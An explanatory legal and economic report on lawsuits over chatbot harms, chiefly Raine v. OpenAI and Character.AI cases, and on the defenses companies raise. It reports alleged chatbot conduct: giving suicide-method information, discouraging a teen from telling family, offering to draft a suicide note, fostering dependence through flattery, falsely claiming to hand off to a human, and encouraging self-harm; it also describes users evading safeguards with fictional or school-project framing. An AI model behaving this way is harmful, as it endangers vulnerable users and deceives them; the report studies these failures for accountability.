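# The defenses AI companies raise in user-harm lawsuits and their effect on safety incentives

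## The lawsuits, and how liability is meant to reward safety

In user-harm lawsuits, people who used a chatbot, or relatives of people who died, sue the company that made it. Most of these suits rest on tort law, which decides when someone who causes an injury must pay for it. The plaintiffs blame chatbots for suicides, delusions, killings and false statements about real people. In this report, a defense is any argument a company makes to defeat or reduce a claim, whether it denies part of the claim or gives a separate reason for not paying.

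Lawyers and economists usually say injurers should pay both to compensate victims and to give other companies a reason to prevent similar injuries. A successful defense reduces or eliminates what a company owes, which may also weaken that incentive, though how much varies greatly between defenses. The law discussed here is mainly American, and courts have settled very little of it.

### Garcia and Raine

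The current wave of lawsuits began in October 2024, when Megan Garcia sued in federal court in Florida. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February at age 14. For about ten months he had used Character.AI, an app where people talk with chatbots that play fictional characters. Garcia alleges that he became dependent on the app and withdrew from his family and his school basketball team. She also alleges that the chatbots drew him into sexual conversations and passed themselves off as real people, and that he was messaging one of them shortly before he died.

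She sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. Her lawyers at Tech Justice Law say Google gave significant help in launching and sustaining the app. *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* lists her claims as product liability, negligence, intentional infliction of emotional distress, unjust enrichment, wrongful death and breach of Florida's consumer protection statute. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of them go ahead and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any jury had heard the evidence.

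Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on August 26, 2025. Their son Adam had died by suicide that April at age 16. According to the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025), he began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024 for geometry and chemistry homework, and by late fall he was telling it about numbness, anxiety and thoughts of suicide. The Raines allege that over the following months the chatbot gave him information about methods, discouraged him from letting his family see his plans, and offered to draft a suicide note, while sometimes adding crisis resources.

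Much of the Raines' case concerns the records of OpenAI's automatic moderation system, which scores messages for signs of self-harm. They allege that it flagged 377 of Adam's messages, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that the flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025, but nothing ended the conversations. ChatGPT did refuse requests for the full text of copyrighted books, which the Raines cite as proof that OpenAI already had a safer design available. They also allege that the moderation system scored the last image Adam uploaded at 0% risk. This supports their claim that the safeguard was defective, but it is in tension with their claim that the software could reliably have detected the danger.

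In their complaint, the Raines blame the failure on a product launch. They allege that Altman moved the release of the model GPT-4o forward to May 13, 2024, one day before a Google event, and so compressed months of planned safety testing into a week. They cite figures that OpenAI published later. GPT-4o scored 100% on self-harm instructions when testers put one harmful question at a time, but only 73.5% in conversations of several turns, which is how people use it.

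The Raines bring seven claims. Two are for strict product liability, which makes a seller pay for a defective product without proof of carelessness. One of these concerns ChatGPT's design and the other a failure to warn. Two more allege negligence, a failure to take reasonable care, on the same two grounds. The fifth invokes California's Unfair Competition Law. The last two are a wrongful death claim, which compensates the family for its own loss, and a survival action, which carries on the claim Adam would have had if he had lived. The Raines want damages and a court order requiring OpenAI to end self-harm conversations automatically, verify users' ages and provide parental controls. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death and says the chatbot directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, as Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025).

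### The coordinated cases in San Francisco

*Raine* is now part of a coordinated group of cases. California allows one judge to manage similar suits from different counties in a Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding (JCCP). Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated 12 cases from four counties as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, JCCP 5431, in the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (February 3, 2026). OpenAI supported coordination. The Raines and First County Bank, the plaintiff in a suit over a murder-suicide in Connecticut, opposed it. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reported 13 cases, probably because the plaintiffs had listed one more, which Murphy left out for lack of proper notice.

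Under coordination, unlike in a class action, each plaintiff keeps a separate claim and must prove a separate injury, and the judge can still send the cases to separate trials. The cases share pretrial preparation, with one set of document requests and one set of rulings on common questions. The plaintiffs' lawyers predicted in their memorandum requesting coordination that OpenAI would raise the same defenses in every case. If they are right, a single ruling on a defense could determine how all the cases proceed.

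The memorandum covers the first eight suits, all of which concern GPT-4o and harms from April 2025 onward. Five are over deaths, including those of two boys aged 16 and 17. The plaintiffs in the other three survived what their lawyers call AI-related delusional disorder. The plaintiffs all claim that OpenAI released the product without reasonable testing or warnings, and that it built the product to foster psychological dependence by storing intimate details in memory, using human-like mannerisms, and flattering and agreeing with the user. In four of the death cases, the families also claim that OpenAI broke the California statute against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide.

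The group of lawsuits has grown quickly. It held 19 suits when the court appointed lead lawyers for the plaintiffs (Lanier Law Firm, *Rachel Lanier Appointed Co-Lead Counsel in California ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation*). In October, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more, which it expected to join the group. One is on behalf of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old. His father, Charbel, told KQED that the chatbot convinced his son that a person of his character was bound to suffer (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, 2026). By December 1, the total was 33 (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026).

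The rulings so far are procedural. Murphy's February order froze the cases, including any challenge to the complaints, until a permanent judge took over. That judge, Ethan Schulman, approved four co-lead lawyers, a liaison lawyer and a six-member steering committee for the plaintiffs in August, as MLex reported in *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). MLex names Microsoft as a defendant alongside OpenAI. As of early December 2026, Schulman appears not to have set a trial date or ruled on any of OpenAI's defenses.

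Other suits are proceeding outside the group. Richard Seeborg, a federal judge in San Francisco, refused to halt or dismiss a case over a murder-suicide on the sole ground that a similar one was pending in state court, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes a Florida suit on behalf of a victim of the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University.

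### What a plaintiff must prove

A negligence claim has four parts. The plaintiff must show that each is more likely true than not, so the company can defeat the claim by defeating any one of them. The first part is duty, a legal obligation for the company to take reasonable care toward the injured person. The second is breach, a failure to take that care. The third is causation, a sufficient link between the breach and the injury. The fourth is damage, an injury of a kind the law compensates.

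In the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint*, the Raines plead that OpenAI owed a duty to all foreseeable users and could foresee teenagers turning to ChatGPT in a crisis. The alleged breaches are rushed testing, the lack of a hard stop for conversations about suicide, and conflicting internal instructions that required the model to refuse requests about self-harm but also to "assume best intentions" and not ask users what they intended. On causation, the Raines plead that these choices were a "substantial factor" in Adam's death. California courts use this phrase, and it allows for other causes besides the defendant's conduct. The damage is Adam's death, his suffering before it, and his family's loss.

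Under strict product liability, a plaintiff must prove that the product was defective but need not prove that the maker was careless. California has two tests for a defective design, and the Raines plead both. A product fails the first if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when it is used in a way the maker could foresee. It fails the second if the dangers of the design outweigh its benefits, and plaintiffs usually point to a safer design that the maker could feasibly have chosen. A product can also be defective if it lacks a warning about dangers the maker knew or could have known about.

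These rules apply only to products. *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), a set of slides from George Mason University, notes that once a court classifies a chatbot as a product, a well-developed body of law applies to it. OpenAI maintains that ChatGPT is a service.

Negligence and strict liability create more similar incentives to be careful than their names suggest. A company that took reasonable care wins a negligence case even if someone was hurt, but under strict liability it still pays if its product was defective. However, under California's second test, a design is defective if its risks exceed its benefits, so adopting a cheap and effective safeguard also helps a company defend against a strict liability claim.

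### Where a defense can end a case

A lawsuit passes through several stages, and a company can win at each. After the plaintiff files a complaint, the company may file a motion to dismiss (called a demurrer in California state courts), arguing that the claim would fail even if every alleged fact were true. If the case survives, it moves to discovery, in which the sides exchange documents and question witnesses under oath. The company may then seek summary judgment, a ruling without trial, by arguing that the evidence leaves no important fact in real dispute. Any remaining claims go to a jury, and the losing side can appeal the verdict. The parties can settle at any point, as they did in *Garcia* after most of the claims had survived the motion to dismiss.

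When Conway denied the motion to dismiss Garcia's claims, she found that the allegations, if true, could add up to a valid claim, not that the app had harmed anyone. A judge who grants such a motion makes no finding that the product was safe. In the Florida State University case, OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. This kind of argument belongs at this stage because whether a duty exists is a question of law for the judge. Juries usually decide whether a company was careless and whether its carelessness caused a death, unless the evidence points only one way.

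An early win is worth more to a company than a late one, even if both avoid the same payout. The San Francisco Superior Court plaintiffs estimated that preparing their first eight cases would take depositions of at least 20 company employees, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses, along with terabytes of documents. A defense that ends the case before this work begins spares the company the expense and keeps its internal records on testing and known risks from the plaintiffs. Those records create much of the pressure to settle. A defense that a jury weighs comes too late to prevent the expense or the disclosure, and its outcome is harder to predict.

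A defense's effect on safety depends on whether the company's precautions affect the outcome. A care-dependent defense succeeds only if the company took adequate precautions. The clearest example is denial of breach, in which the company argues that it was careful enough. Other defenses are care-independent, such as an immunity statute that covers a whole class of services, and they succeed or fail regardless of how careful the company was.

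The two distinctions overlap because a judge deciding a motion to dismiss must assume that the complaint is true, and the complaint nearly always alleges carelessness. A company can therefore seldom win at that stage by proving how careful it was, so the defenses that end cases early tend to be care-independent. But a care-independent defense can also succeed later, before a jury. For instance, the company may argue that the user would have died whatever the chatbot had written.

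### Pricing a precaution

The economic account of liability starts from the negligence test in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York Harbor and sunk while its attendant was ashore, and Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether leaving it unattended was negligent. Under his test, the owner is negligent if the burden of the precaution (B) is less than the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the resulting loss (L), or B < P × L. Economists read P as the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability, since few precautions remove a risk entirely. If courts apply the test accurately, skipping a worthwhile precaution will cost a company more in expected damages than it saves, so the company will take the precaution.

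Victims can often prevent accidents too. In *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), the economist Steven Shavell analyzed how liability rules affect the care that injurers and victims take. If injurers always pay in full, victims have no financial reason to be careful, and if injurers never pay, the injurers have no such reason. A negligence rule can give both a reason. Injurers take reasonable care to avoid liability, and victims take care because they then bear the losses from accidents that still happen. Strict liability has the same effect if injurers have a defense against victims who were careless.

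Shavell's result offers a legitimate rationale for defenses based on the user's conduct, since users and parents control some precautions that the company does not. But it assumes that the victim can understand the risk and respond to it. A 14-year-old or a delusional adult may be unable to do either, and making such a person bear the loss produces little extra care.

A short formula shows what a defense does to the company's side of the bargain. Let C be the yearly cost of a safeguard and ΔH the yearly harm it prevents, in dollars. Let q be the share of harms that lead to a claim, and p the chance that the company's defense succeeds. Assume that courts set damages equal to the harm. The company then pays for a given harm only if someone sues and the defense fails, so the safeguard lowers its expected bill by (1 − p) × q × ΔH. It gains from the safeguard if

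(1 − p) × q × ΔH > C.

A hypothetical company's chatbot contributes to 20 serious injuries a year, each causing a $5 million loss. A safeguard that costs $10 million a year would cut the number of injuries to eight. Annual harm would fall from $100 million to $40 million, so ΔH is $60 million. Assuming every injury leads to a claim, q is 1.

| Defense | Yearly cost without the safeguard | Yearly cost with it | Cheaper choice |
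|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 million | $10 million + $40 million = $50 million | Adopt |
| Care-independent, succeeds half the time | $50 million | $10 million + $20 million = $30 million | Adopt |
| Care-independent, succeeds 90% of the time | $10 million | $10 million + $4 million = $14 million | Skip |
| Open only to companies that adopt the safeguard, and then always succeeds | $100 million | $10 million + $0 = $10 million | Adopt |

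In this example, a care-independent defense changes the company's decision once its chance of success, p, exceeds about 83%, the point where (1 − p) × $60 million equals $10 million. Below that, the defense costs victims money, but the company still adopts the safeguard. Above it, the company saves a little by skipping the safeguard, and 12 more people a year suffer serious injury.

The tipping point depends on q. If only half of injuries lead to claims, it falls to about 67%, and if one in five does, it falls to about 17%. When few victims sue, even a weak defense can therefore change the decision. Families often don't know what a chatbot wrote. The Raines say that OpenAI's part in their son's death would have stayed hidden if they hadn't searched his devices. Punitive damages, which the Raines also seek, can in principle make up for the claims that are never brought. For example, if half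 of victims sue, doubling the award restores the original incentive.

In the last row of the table, by contrast, adopting the safeguard costs the company $10 million and saves it $100 million in liability, a stronger incentive than having no defense at all. But the eight people the safeguard fails to protect get no compensation, and the company would be willing to spend up to $100 million on a safeguard that prevents only $60 million of harm. Once it has the defense, the company also has no further reason to improve. A second safeguard that cost $5 million and prevented four more injuries, worth $20 million, would save the company money if it had no defense, but with the defense it would only add to the company's expenses.

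Real defenses often lie between these poles, because care changes the odds without settling them. Write p₀ and H₀ for the chance of success and the yearly harm without the safeguard, and p₁ and H₁ for the same quantities with it. The company gains if

q × [(1 − p₀) × H₀ − (1 − p₁) × H₁] > C.

When p₀ and p₁ are equal, this reduces to the first formula. The troubling case is when p₁ is lower than p₀, because the precaution then weakens the defense. That could happen in a case like *Raine*, where the 377 flagged messages are among the family's best evidence that OpenAI had notice of the danger. A company that never scored its users' messages would have no such record. Suppose the invented company's safeguard is a monitoring system, and the knowledge it provides cuts the chance of a successful defense from 90% to 50%. The yearly cost then rises from $10 million to $30 million, so the company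 would save money by not monitoring. Courts can limit the problem by holding companies responsible for dangers they could have discovered as well as those they knew about, as California's failure-to-warn rule does.

### Limits of the model

A safeguard may cost much more than the engineering work if it delays a launch. The Raines' central accusation is that OpenAI cut its testing short to beat Google to market, and their lawyer, Jay Edelson, told Fortune (2025) that he expects to prove that the decision raised the company's value by hundreds of billions of dollars. If a delay costs anywhere near that much, C is far larger than any plausible ΔH from a few dozen lawsuits, and ordinary damages would not change the decision with or without a defense, though punitive damages might. Liability probably has more influence over cheaper precautions that delay nothing, such as a hard stop added to a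 product already on sale, than over the date of a launch.

Companies also have reasons to take care that no defense can remove. If each serious injury cost the invented company $1 million in lost customers, preventing 12 of them would save $12 million, enough to pay for the safeguard even with p at 100%. Shavell and A. Mitchell Polinsky argued in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010) that, for widely sold products, market pressure and regulation often provide most of the incentive for safety, and that the benefits of product liability may not justify its large legal costs. Their argument depends on customers being able to see the danger. The Raines allege that parents could not see their children's conversations and had no reason to suspect a homework tool. If that is typical, a company's reputation will suffer little until a lawsuit or a journalist reveals the facts. A defense that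 ends cases before discovery may therefore weaken the pressure from reputation as well as from damages.

Regulation can require the safeguard directly. Shavell argued in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that liability works better when companies know more about their risks than a regulator does, which is plausible for a model whose maker holds all the conversation logs. Regulation works better when victims are unlikely to sue or the company could not pay. Public enforcement can also address conduct that no private plaintiff challenges. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on a single day in October 2026, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026).

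Liability deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. If the invented company had only $30 million in assets and no insurance, claims of $40 million would ruin it just as claims of $100 million would, so its owners would gain nothing from a safeguard that reduced claims from $100 million to $40 million. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. The problem looks less pressing for OpenAI, which the Raines say was worth $300 billion, than for a small developer of companion apps, which might keep skipping the safeguard even if courts rejected every defense.

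The last limit is that liability can be too broad as well as too narrow. A company that pays for all the harm it causes still collects only part of the benefit it creates. Suppose the invented company earns $40 million a year before paying for safeguards and injuries, and its users get $200 million of benefit beyond what they pay. Under full liability with no defense, the safeguard and the eight remaining injuries cost it $50 million. Unless it can raise its price, it will close the service, and users will lose far more than the injuries cost. Under a negligence rule, it would adopt the safeguard, owe nothing for the eight remaining injuries and stay open. A chatbot maker could cause a similar loss without closing, by having its model refuse to discuss distress at all, even with people who find such conversations helpful and have no one else to talk to at the time.

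## The argument that the user broke the rules

OpenAI filed its answer to the Raines' complaint on November 25, 2025, and much of it concerned Adam's own conduct. The company argued that if anything caused his death, it was at least partly his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT," as NBC News reported in *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. OpenAI also argued that the death had other causes.

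OpenAI bases its charge of misuse on its terms of use. People under 18 may not use ChatGPT without the consent of a parent or guardian. Users must follow policies that forbid using it for suicide or self-harm, a rule PC Gamer quoted from the filing. They also may not "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations," according to *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*. The Raines themselves say Adam got past ChatGPT's warnings by giving harmless reasons for his questions, such as that he was "building a character." OpenAI also cites a section limiting its liability, in which users agree to use ChatGPT "at your sole risk."

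The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had broken the terms "by engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act," Carrier Management (2025) reported. Edelson says OpenAI twice changed its Model Spec, the rulebook for its models' behavior, to require ChatGPT to discuss self-harm. If a jury agrees, it would be finding that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to continue conversations that the terms prohibited.

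No judge in these lawsuits has ruled on the argument that the user broke the rules. A defendant that leaves a defense out of its answer may lose the right to raise it later, so lawyers tend to list every defense they might want. Companies that blame the user or cite their terms may be making any of four arguments. Misuse can defeat a claim entirely, while comparative fault usually reduces the damages. A waiver or liability cap relies on the user's agreement to give up all or part of a claim. An arbitration clause leaves the claim intact but moves it from a court to a private decision-maker.

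### Misuse that a maker should expect

A company can defeat a product liability claim in California by proving misuse. The state's standard jury instruction requires the misuse to have been "so highly extraordinary" that the company could not reasonably have foreseen it, and to count as the sole cause of the harm. This defense doesn't depend on anyone's consent to the terms, so it can work against children, heirs and strangers who never saw them. For the same reason, a company can't establish it just by showing that the user broke the terms.

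Lawyers call a use of a product "foreseeable misuse" if it goes against the instructions but the maker should expect it and design for it. The classic example is a car crash. In *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), General Motors argued that it did not make cars to collide with things. A federal appeals court replied that collisions were foreseeable, so the company had to take reasonable care to limit the injuries they caused.

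By this test, OpenAI's age rule does little to help its defense, because teenagers predictably use a tool that does homework. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, according to its *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), so parents did not have those controls to go with the consent rule while Adam was using ChatGPT.

The self-harm rule may even hurt OpenAI, since the company presumably expected some users to break it when it wrote it. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.15% of users each week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, according to *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026). That would be about 1.35 million of the 900 million weekly users OpenAI reported in February 2026. OpenAI published the estimate after Adam's death, but the moderation system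 that flagged 377 of his messages was already running while he was alive.

OpenAI's best argument comes from the rule against bypassing safeguards, because someone who lies about the purpose of a question is deliberately defeating a precaution. However, the lie was simple, and the Raines' complaint alleges that ChatGPT suggested it by offering to discuss methods for "writing or world-building." The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found the same weakness when its researchers posed as 13-year-olds. ChatGPT typically warned them about risky behavior, but once they mentioned a presentation or school project, it gave them detailed plans for drug use, extreme dieting or self-injury (Fortune, 2025). The group published its test in August 2025, too late to show what OpenAI knew in April. But the results suggest that ordinary testing would have exposed the problem, which matters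 because the legal question is what the company could reasonably have foreseen.

If the misuse defense fails, the Raines must still prove that ChatGPT was defective or that OpenAI was careless. In a similar suit over the death of 23-year-old Zane Shamblin, the plaintiffs propose safer designs, including ending conversations about self-harm and reliably escalating crises, according to McGuireWoods (2025).

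### How safeguards hold up in conversation

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation gets longer. This complicates a misuse defense, because a user who keeps talking breaks no rule. Peart and her colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute cite the admission in their study of a related weakness. They tested whether models respond as well to distress that emerges gradually as to the same distress stated all at once.

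Every test conversation used the same 21 user messages, which asked for everyday help such as replying to a friend or cooking with few ingredients. The researchers worked with three community mental health support workers to write nine scenarios covering depression, psychosis and domestic abuse at three levels of severity. Each scenario had five signs of distress, such as poor sleep or withdrawal from friends. In one version, the user revealed all five in the last message, and in the other, the user revealed one each in messages 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21. Two of the support workers set the minimum acceptable reply for each scenario. These minimums ranged from gently suggesting that the user seek help to putting the user's safety before the task.

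The researchers ran more than 7,400 conversations with six models, including controls with no signs of distress. They measured how often each model's final reply met the support workers' standard:

| Model | All signs in one message | Signs spread out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |
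| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |

Models could score low without ignoring the user. GPT-5.5 suggested some kind of support in 71% of the conversations with spread-out signs, but the support workers usually expected a firmer response. The workers barely lowered their expectations when the signs were spread out.

Both versions were equally long, so the study measures the effect of spreading signs out, not of length. Kalinich and colleagues tested length by inserting statements into therapy transcripts after up to 200 turns. According to Peart and colleagues, models flagged suicidal thoughts less reliably the later the thoughts appeared.

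The study is of limited use for judging *Raine*. It did not test GPT-4o, and its scenarios contained no explicit crisis, whereas Adam spoke openly about suicide. The researchers also accessed the models through a developer interface, without the safety classifiers and memory that a consumer app may add.

The results could matter more in later cases, because the study makes it harder for a company to argue that it could not have foreseen a model missing distress that a user hinted at over many messages. The smaller drops for the two Claude models suggest that better designs are feasible, although the study cannot explain the difference. A Claude model graded the replies, which could introduce bias, but its scores closely matched those of a researcher who scored 80 replies without knowing which version they came from.

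### Dividing the fault

In its answer, OpenAI also blames Adam's "failure to heed warnings, obtain help, or otherwise exercise reasonable care" and others' failure to respond to his distress. This is an argument for comparative fault, under which a jury assigns each responsible person a percentage of the blame. The California Supreme Court adopted the rule for negligence in *Li v. Yellow Cab* (1975) and extended it to strict product liability in *Daly v. General Motors* (1978). In California, someone who is 70% at fault can still recover 30% of the damages. Florida and Texas generally deny any recovery to someone who is more than half at fault.

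Comparative fault doesn't require a contract either, though a jury may treat an ignored warning as evidence of carelessness. California juries compare a child's conduct with that of a reasonably careful child of the same age, intelligence and experience. If the user died, the user's share of the fault reduces the family's award, and a parent's own carelessness can reduce that parent's share. If a user attacks a stranger, the stranger is not responsible for the user's conduct. But blaming the user can still save the company money, because a California defendant generally pays only its own percentage of damages for losses such as pain and grief.

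Comparing fault is harder when the company had a duty to protect someone from himself. In *Cowan v. Doering* (1988), the New Jersey Supreme Court held that hospital staff with a duty to prevent a patient's self-harm could not use that self-harm to reduce their liability. If courts impose a similar duty on chatbot makers, OpenAI's argument about Adam's lack of care will be much weaker. If they don't, a jury could weigh his evasion of the safeguards against OpenAI's design choices.

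### Waivers and liability caps

A waiver or cap depends on a contract. OpenAI's terms limit its total liability to the greater of $100 or what the user paid in the previous 12 months, according to ConductAtlas' *Limitation of Liability*. For someone using the free version, the cap is $100 regardless of the injury.

Courts are unlikely to apply a contractual liability cap to every claim. California law voids contracts that excuse a party's own fraud, willful injury or violation of law, and the state's Supreme Court refused to enforce a release of liability for gross negligence in *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007). American courts also generally refuse to let sellers of new products use contracts to avoid liability for defects that injure people. Courts are more likely to enforce waivers of ordinary negligence for services, which gives OpenAI another reason to argue that ChatGPT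 is a service. A US Senate bill, the AI LEAD Act, would restrict waivers.

A waiver is most likely to bind an adult who accepts the terms. In California, an adult's valid release of negligence claims generally also defeats the family's wrongful death claim. Minors can cancel most of their contracts, and if a minor dies, California lets the heirs cancel instead. The terms cannot bind strangers, such as the people shot at Florida State University.

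### Sending the dispute to arbitration

Arbitration clauses have already affected the Character.AI litigation. A.F., a Texas mother who testified before a Senate subcommittee (*Testimony of A.F.*, 2025), sued with another mother in December 2024 on behalf of J.F., who was 17, and B.R., who was 11. A.F. alleges that the chatbots encouraged her son to cut himself and told him that killing his parents would be an understandable response to limits on his screen time. In March 2025, Character.AI asked the court to send both children's claims to arbitration.

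Character.AI first argued that the children had made a contract. J.F. had ticked a box accepting the terms in July 2023, and B.R. had signed up in August 2024 on a screen that displayed a link to the terms. The parents had signed nothing, but the company argued that they were suing only as their children's representatives, so the children's agreement bound them.

Character.AI next argued that an arbitrator, rather than a judge, had to decide whether the children could cancel the arbitration agreement, because a minor's contract is usually valid until the minor cancels it and the terms left "all issues" about the agreement to the arbitrator. It cited *K.F.C. v. Snap* (2022), in which a federal appeals court had reached that conclusion about another minor.

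Character.AI also argued that if the judge did decide the question, the children could not cancel a contract while keeping its benefits. It pointed out that someone had used B.R.'s account after the suit began, and it cited the parents' allegation that J.F. would return to the app "the first chance he gets." The parents had offered this as a sign of addiction, but the company used it as evidence that he wanted to keep the contract.

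The parents called Character.AI's arbitration clause "buried" and unenforceable against children, and complained that the defendants had left them "no practical choice" but to let an arbitrator rule on it, according to MLex's *Character.AI arbitration clause not enforceable against children, parents argue* (2025). On April 23, 2025, Judge Roy Payne granted requests for arbitration from Character.AI, its founders and Google. His brief order referred to reasons he had given orally, according to MLex's *US judge grants Character, Google requests to arbitrate chatbot safety claims* (2025).

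In October, a magistrate judge let one child's claims return to court after the family reported that an arbitrator had found the arbitration clause did not cover them, according to Mealey's *Judge Lifts Arbitration Stay In Family's Chatbot Negligence Suit* (2025). This win only put the family back where it had started, about seven months after the company's motion. A.F. testified that Character.AI had refused to participate once she filed for arbitration, and that its contract capped liability at $100. The company denied ever asserting that cap in her case, according to Ars Technica's *After child's trauma, chatbot maker allegedly forced mom to arbitration*. The company's March motion did not mention a liability cap.

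Courts have divided in cases about other products:

- A California federal court sent a minor's claims to arbitration even though her lawyers had written to cancel all her contracts with the company, as Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Holds That Minors Can Be Bound To Arbitration* (2025) explains.
- In a case against the TV company Roku, another held six children to a clause that only their parents had accepted, according to *Click, Agree, and Your Kids Are Bound* (2026).
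- A Texas federal court refused to enforce a clause in a drone maker's app after a minor canceled the agreement, as Haynes Boone's *Arbitration in the Fifth* (2025) describes.
- A California state judge rejected an arbitration request by the gaming company Roblox in a child sexual exploitation case, according to The Capitol Forum's *Roblox* (2025). The judge relied on federal law, probably the 2022 statute that lets people alleging sexual assault or harassment stay in court.

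State law also matters when a user dies. In California, an arbitration agreement usually covers the claim the user would have had but, except in medical malpractice cases, not the family's separate wrongful death claim. In Texas, it generally covers both. Strangers and governments can usually still sue in court. The Florida Attorney General, for instance, brought a state suit against OpenAI in June 2026 (Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026)).

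ChatGPT's terms also include an arbitration agreement, as Frankfurt Kurnit noted in discussing a privacy class action. Even so, OpenAI supported coordinating the injury cases in a public court in San Francisco.

Arbitration makes failures harder for outsiders to study. Hearings are private, arbitrators seldom publish their reasons, and their decisions do not bind later courts. The public knows of the Texas arbitrator's ruling because the family reported it to the judge. In *Raine*, by contrast, OpenAI filed Adam's chat transcripts under seal, but the family chose to keep only part of them sealed. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI said it would follow the court's decision on what to make public. Researchers and other developers could learn a good deal from such a public record.

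However, arbitration is private, which may spare an injured child from testifying in public, and an arbitrator can in principle award the same damages as a jury. Companies also usually pay most of the fees in consumer arbitration, so thousands of simultaneous claims can be expensive for them. Nor does suing in court guarantee that the facts become public. *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* (Calvert, 2026) described a likely settlement in *Montoya*, another suit over a minor's suicide, which would end the case without a trial, as happened in *Garcia*.

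### What a prohibition is worth to a company

If courts treated any breach of the terms as a complete defense, the invented company from the previous section could pay a lawyer a few thousand dollars to add a ban on self-harm to its terms, and it would owe nothing when a user broke the rule. A $10 million safeguard would not reduce its liability for those injuries. An enforceable cap of $100 per injury would have nearly the same effect. With 20 injuries a year, the company would owe at most $2,000, and the safeguard would reduce that maximum by $1,200.

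Arbitration affects the calculation by changing how many injuries lead to claims. If the cost and delay discouraged so many families that only one injury in ten led to a claim, the safeguard would reduce the company's expected payments by $6 million, which is less than the safeguard costs. The company would then have reason to skip it even if arbitrators decided every case correctly.

A defense limited to unforeseeable misuse is better for safety because the company still has to pay for failures that testing would have revealed, which gives it a reason to test and to fix what it finds. Careful records would also help it prove that a new method of evasion was unforeseeable. The company also has a reason to enforce its rules, since suspending dangerous accounts prevents injuries it would otherwise have to pay for.

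Enforcement, like monitoring, can create evidence against the company. In April 2026, a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had deepened her ex-boyfriend's fixation on her. She says that OpenAI deactivated his account in 2025 but a member of its safety team restored it the next day, and that she reported him herself that November. According to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, OpenAI says it suspended the account on April 8, when it first learned of the situation. If her allegations are true, OpenAI would struggle to argue that his later misuse was unforeseeable.

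Comparative fault can preserve most of the incentive to take precautions if juries consider those precautions when they assign fault. Suppose juries assign users 30% of the fault when the invented company has no safeguard and 70% when it has one. The company then pays $70 million a year without the safeguard and $22 million with it, of which $12 million is damages and $10 million is for the safeguard. The safeguard saves the company $48 million, compared with $50 million if it had no defense. The company therefore has almost as much reason to act, although victims receive much less.

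The argument for blaming the user is strongest for adults, who control some of the risk and know things the company can't. A novelist, a nurse and a suicidal person may all ask the same question about an overdose, and only the person asking knows why. If a company had to pay whenever an adult lied convincingly, it might refuse all three or demand proof of who they were. Reducing its liability when users deliberately deceive it helps protect honest users' access to answers, though the prospect of lower damages will hardly deter a suicidal person from lying.

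This argument assumes that the product doesn't interfere with users' ability to protect themselves. Shamblin was an adult, but the plaintiffs in his case allege that ChatGPT falsely told him it was handing the conversation to a human, then continued it itself. If that is true, he had reason to think help was coming, and a jury could hardly fault him for not seeking it elsewhere.

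## Section 230: immunity for content supplied by others

OpenAI also invokes Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act in its answer in *Raine*, NBC News reported. Congress passed the law in 1996 to protect online services from lawsuits over what their users post. If it covers ChatGPT's replies, OpenAI could defeat much of the family's case without showing that the company was careful or that Adam misused the product. The main dispute is over who counts as the source of a chatbot's words.

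### The problem Congress wanted to solve

In the early 1990s, an online service could increase its legal risk by moderating. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal court held that CompuServe, which did not review the material on its forums, was liable for defamatory posts only if it knew or should have known about them. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York judge held that Prodigy could be liable as a publisher after an anonymous user accused a brokerage firm of fraud. Prodigy had issued content guidelines and used software to screen for offensive language, and the judge reasoned that this much control made the service responsible for what it let through.

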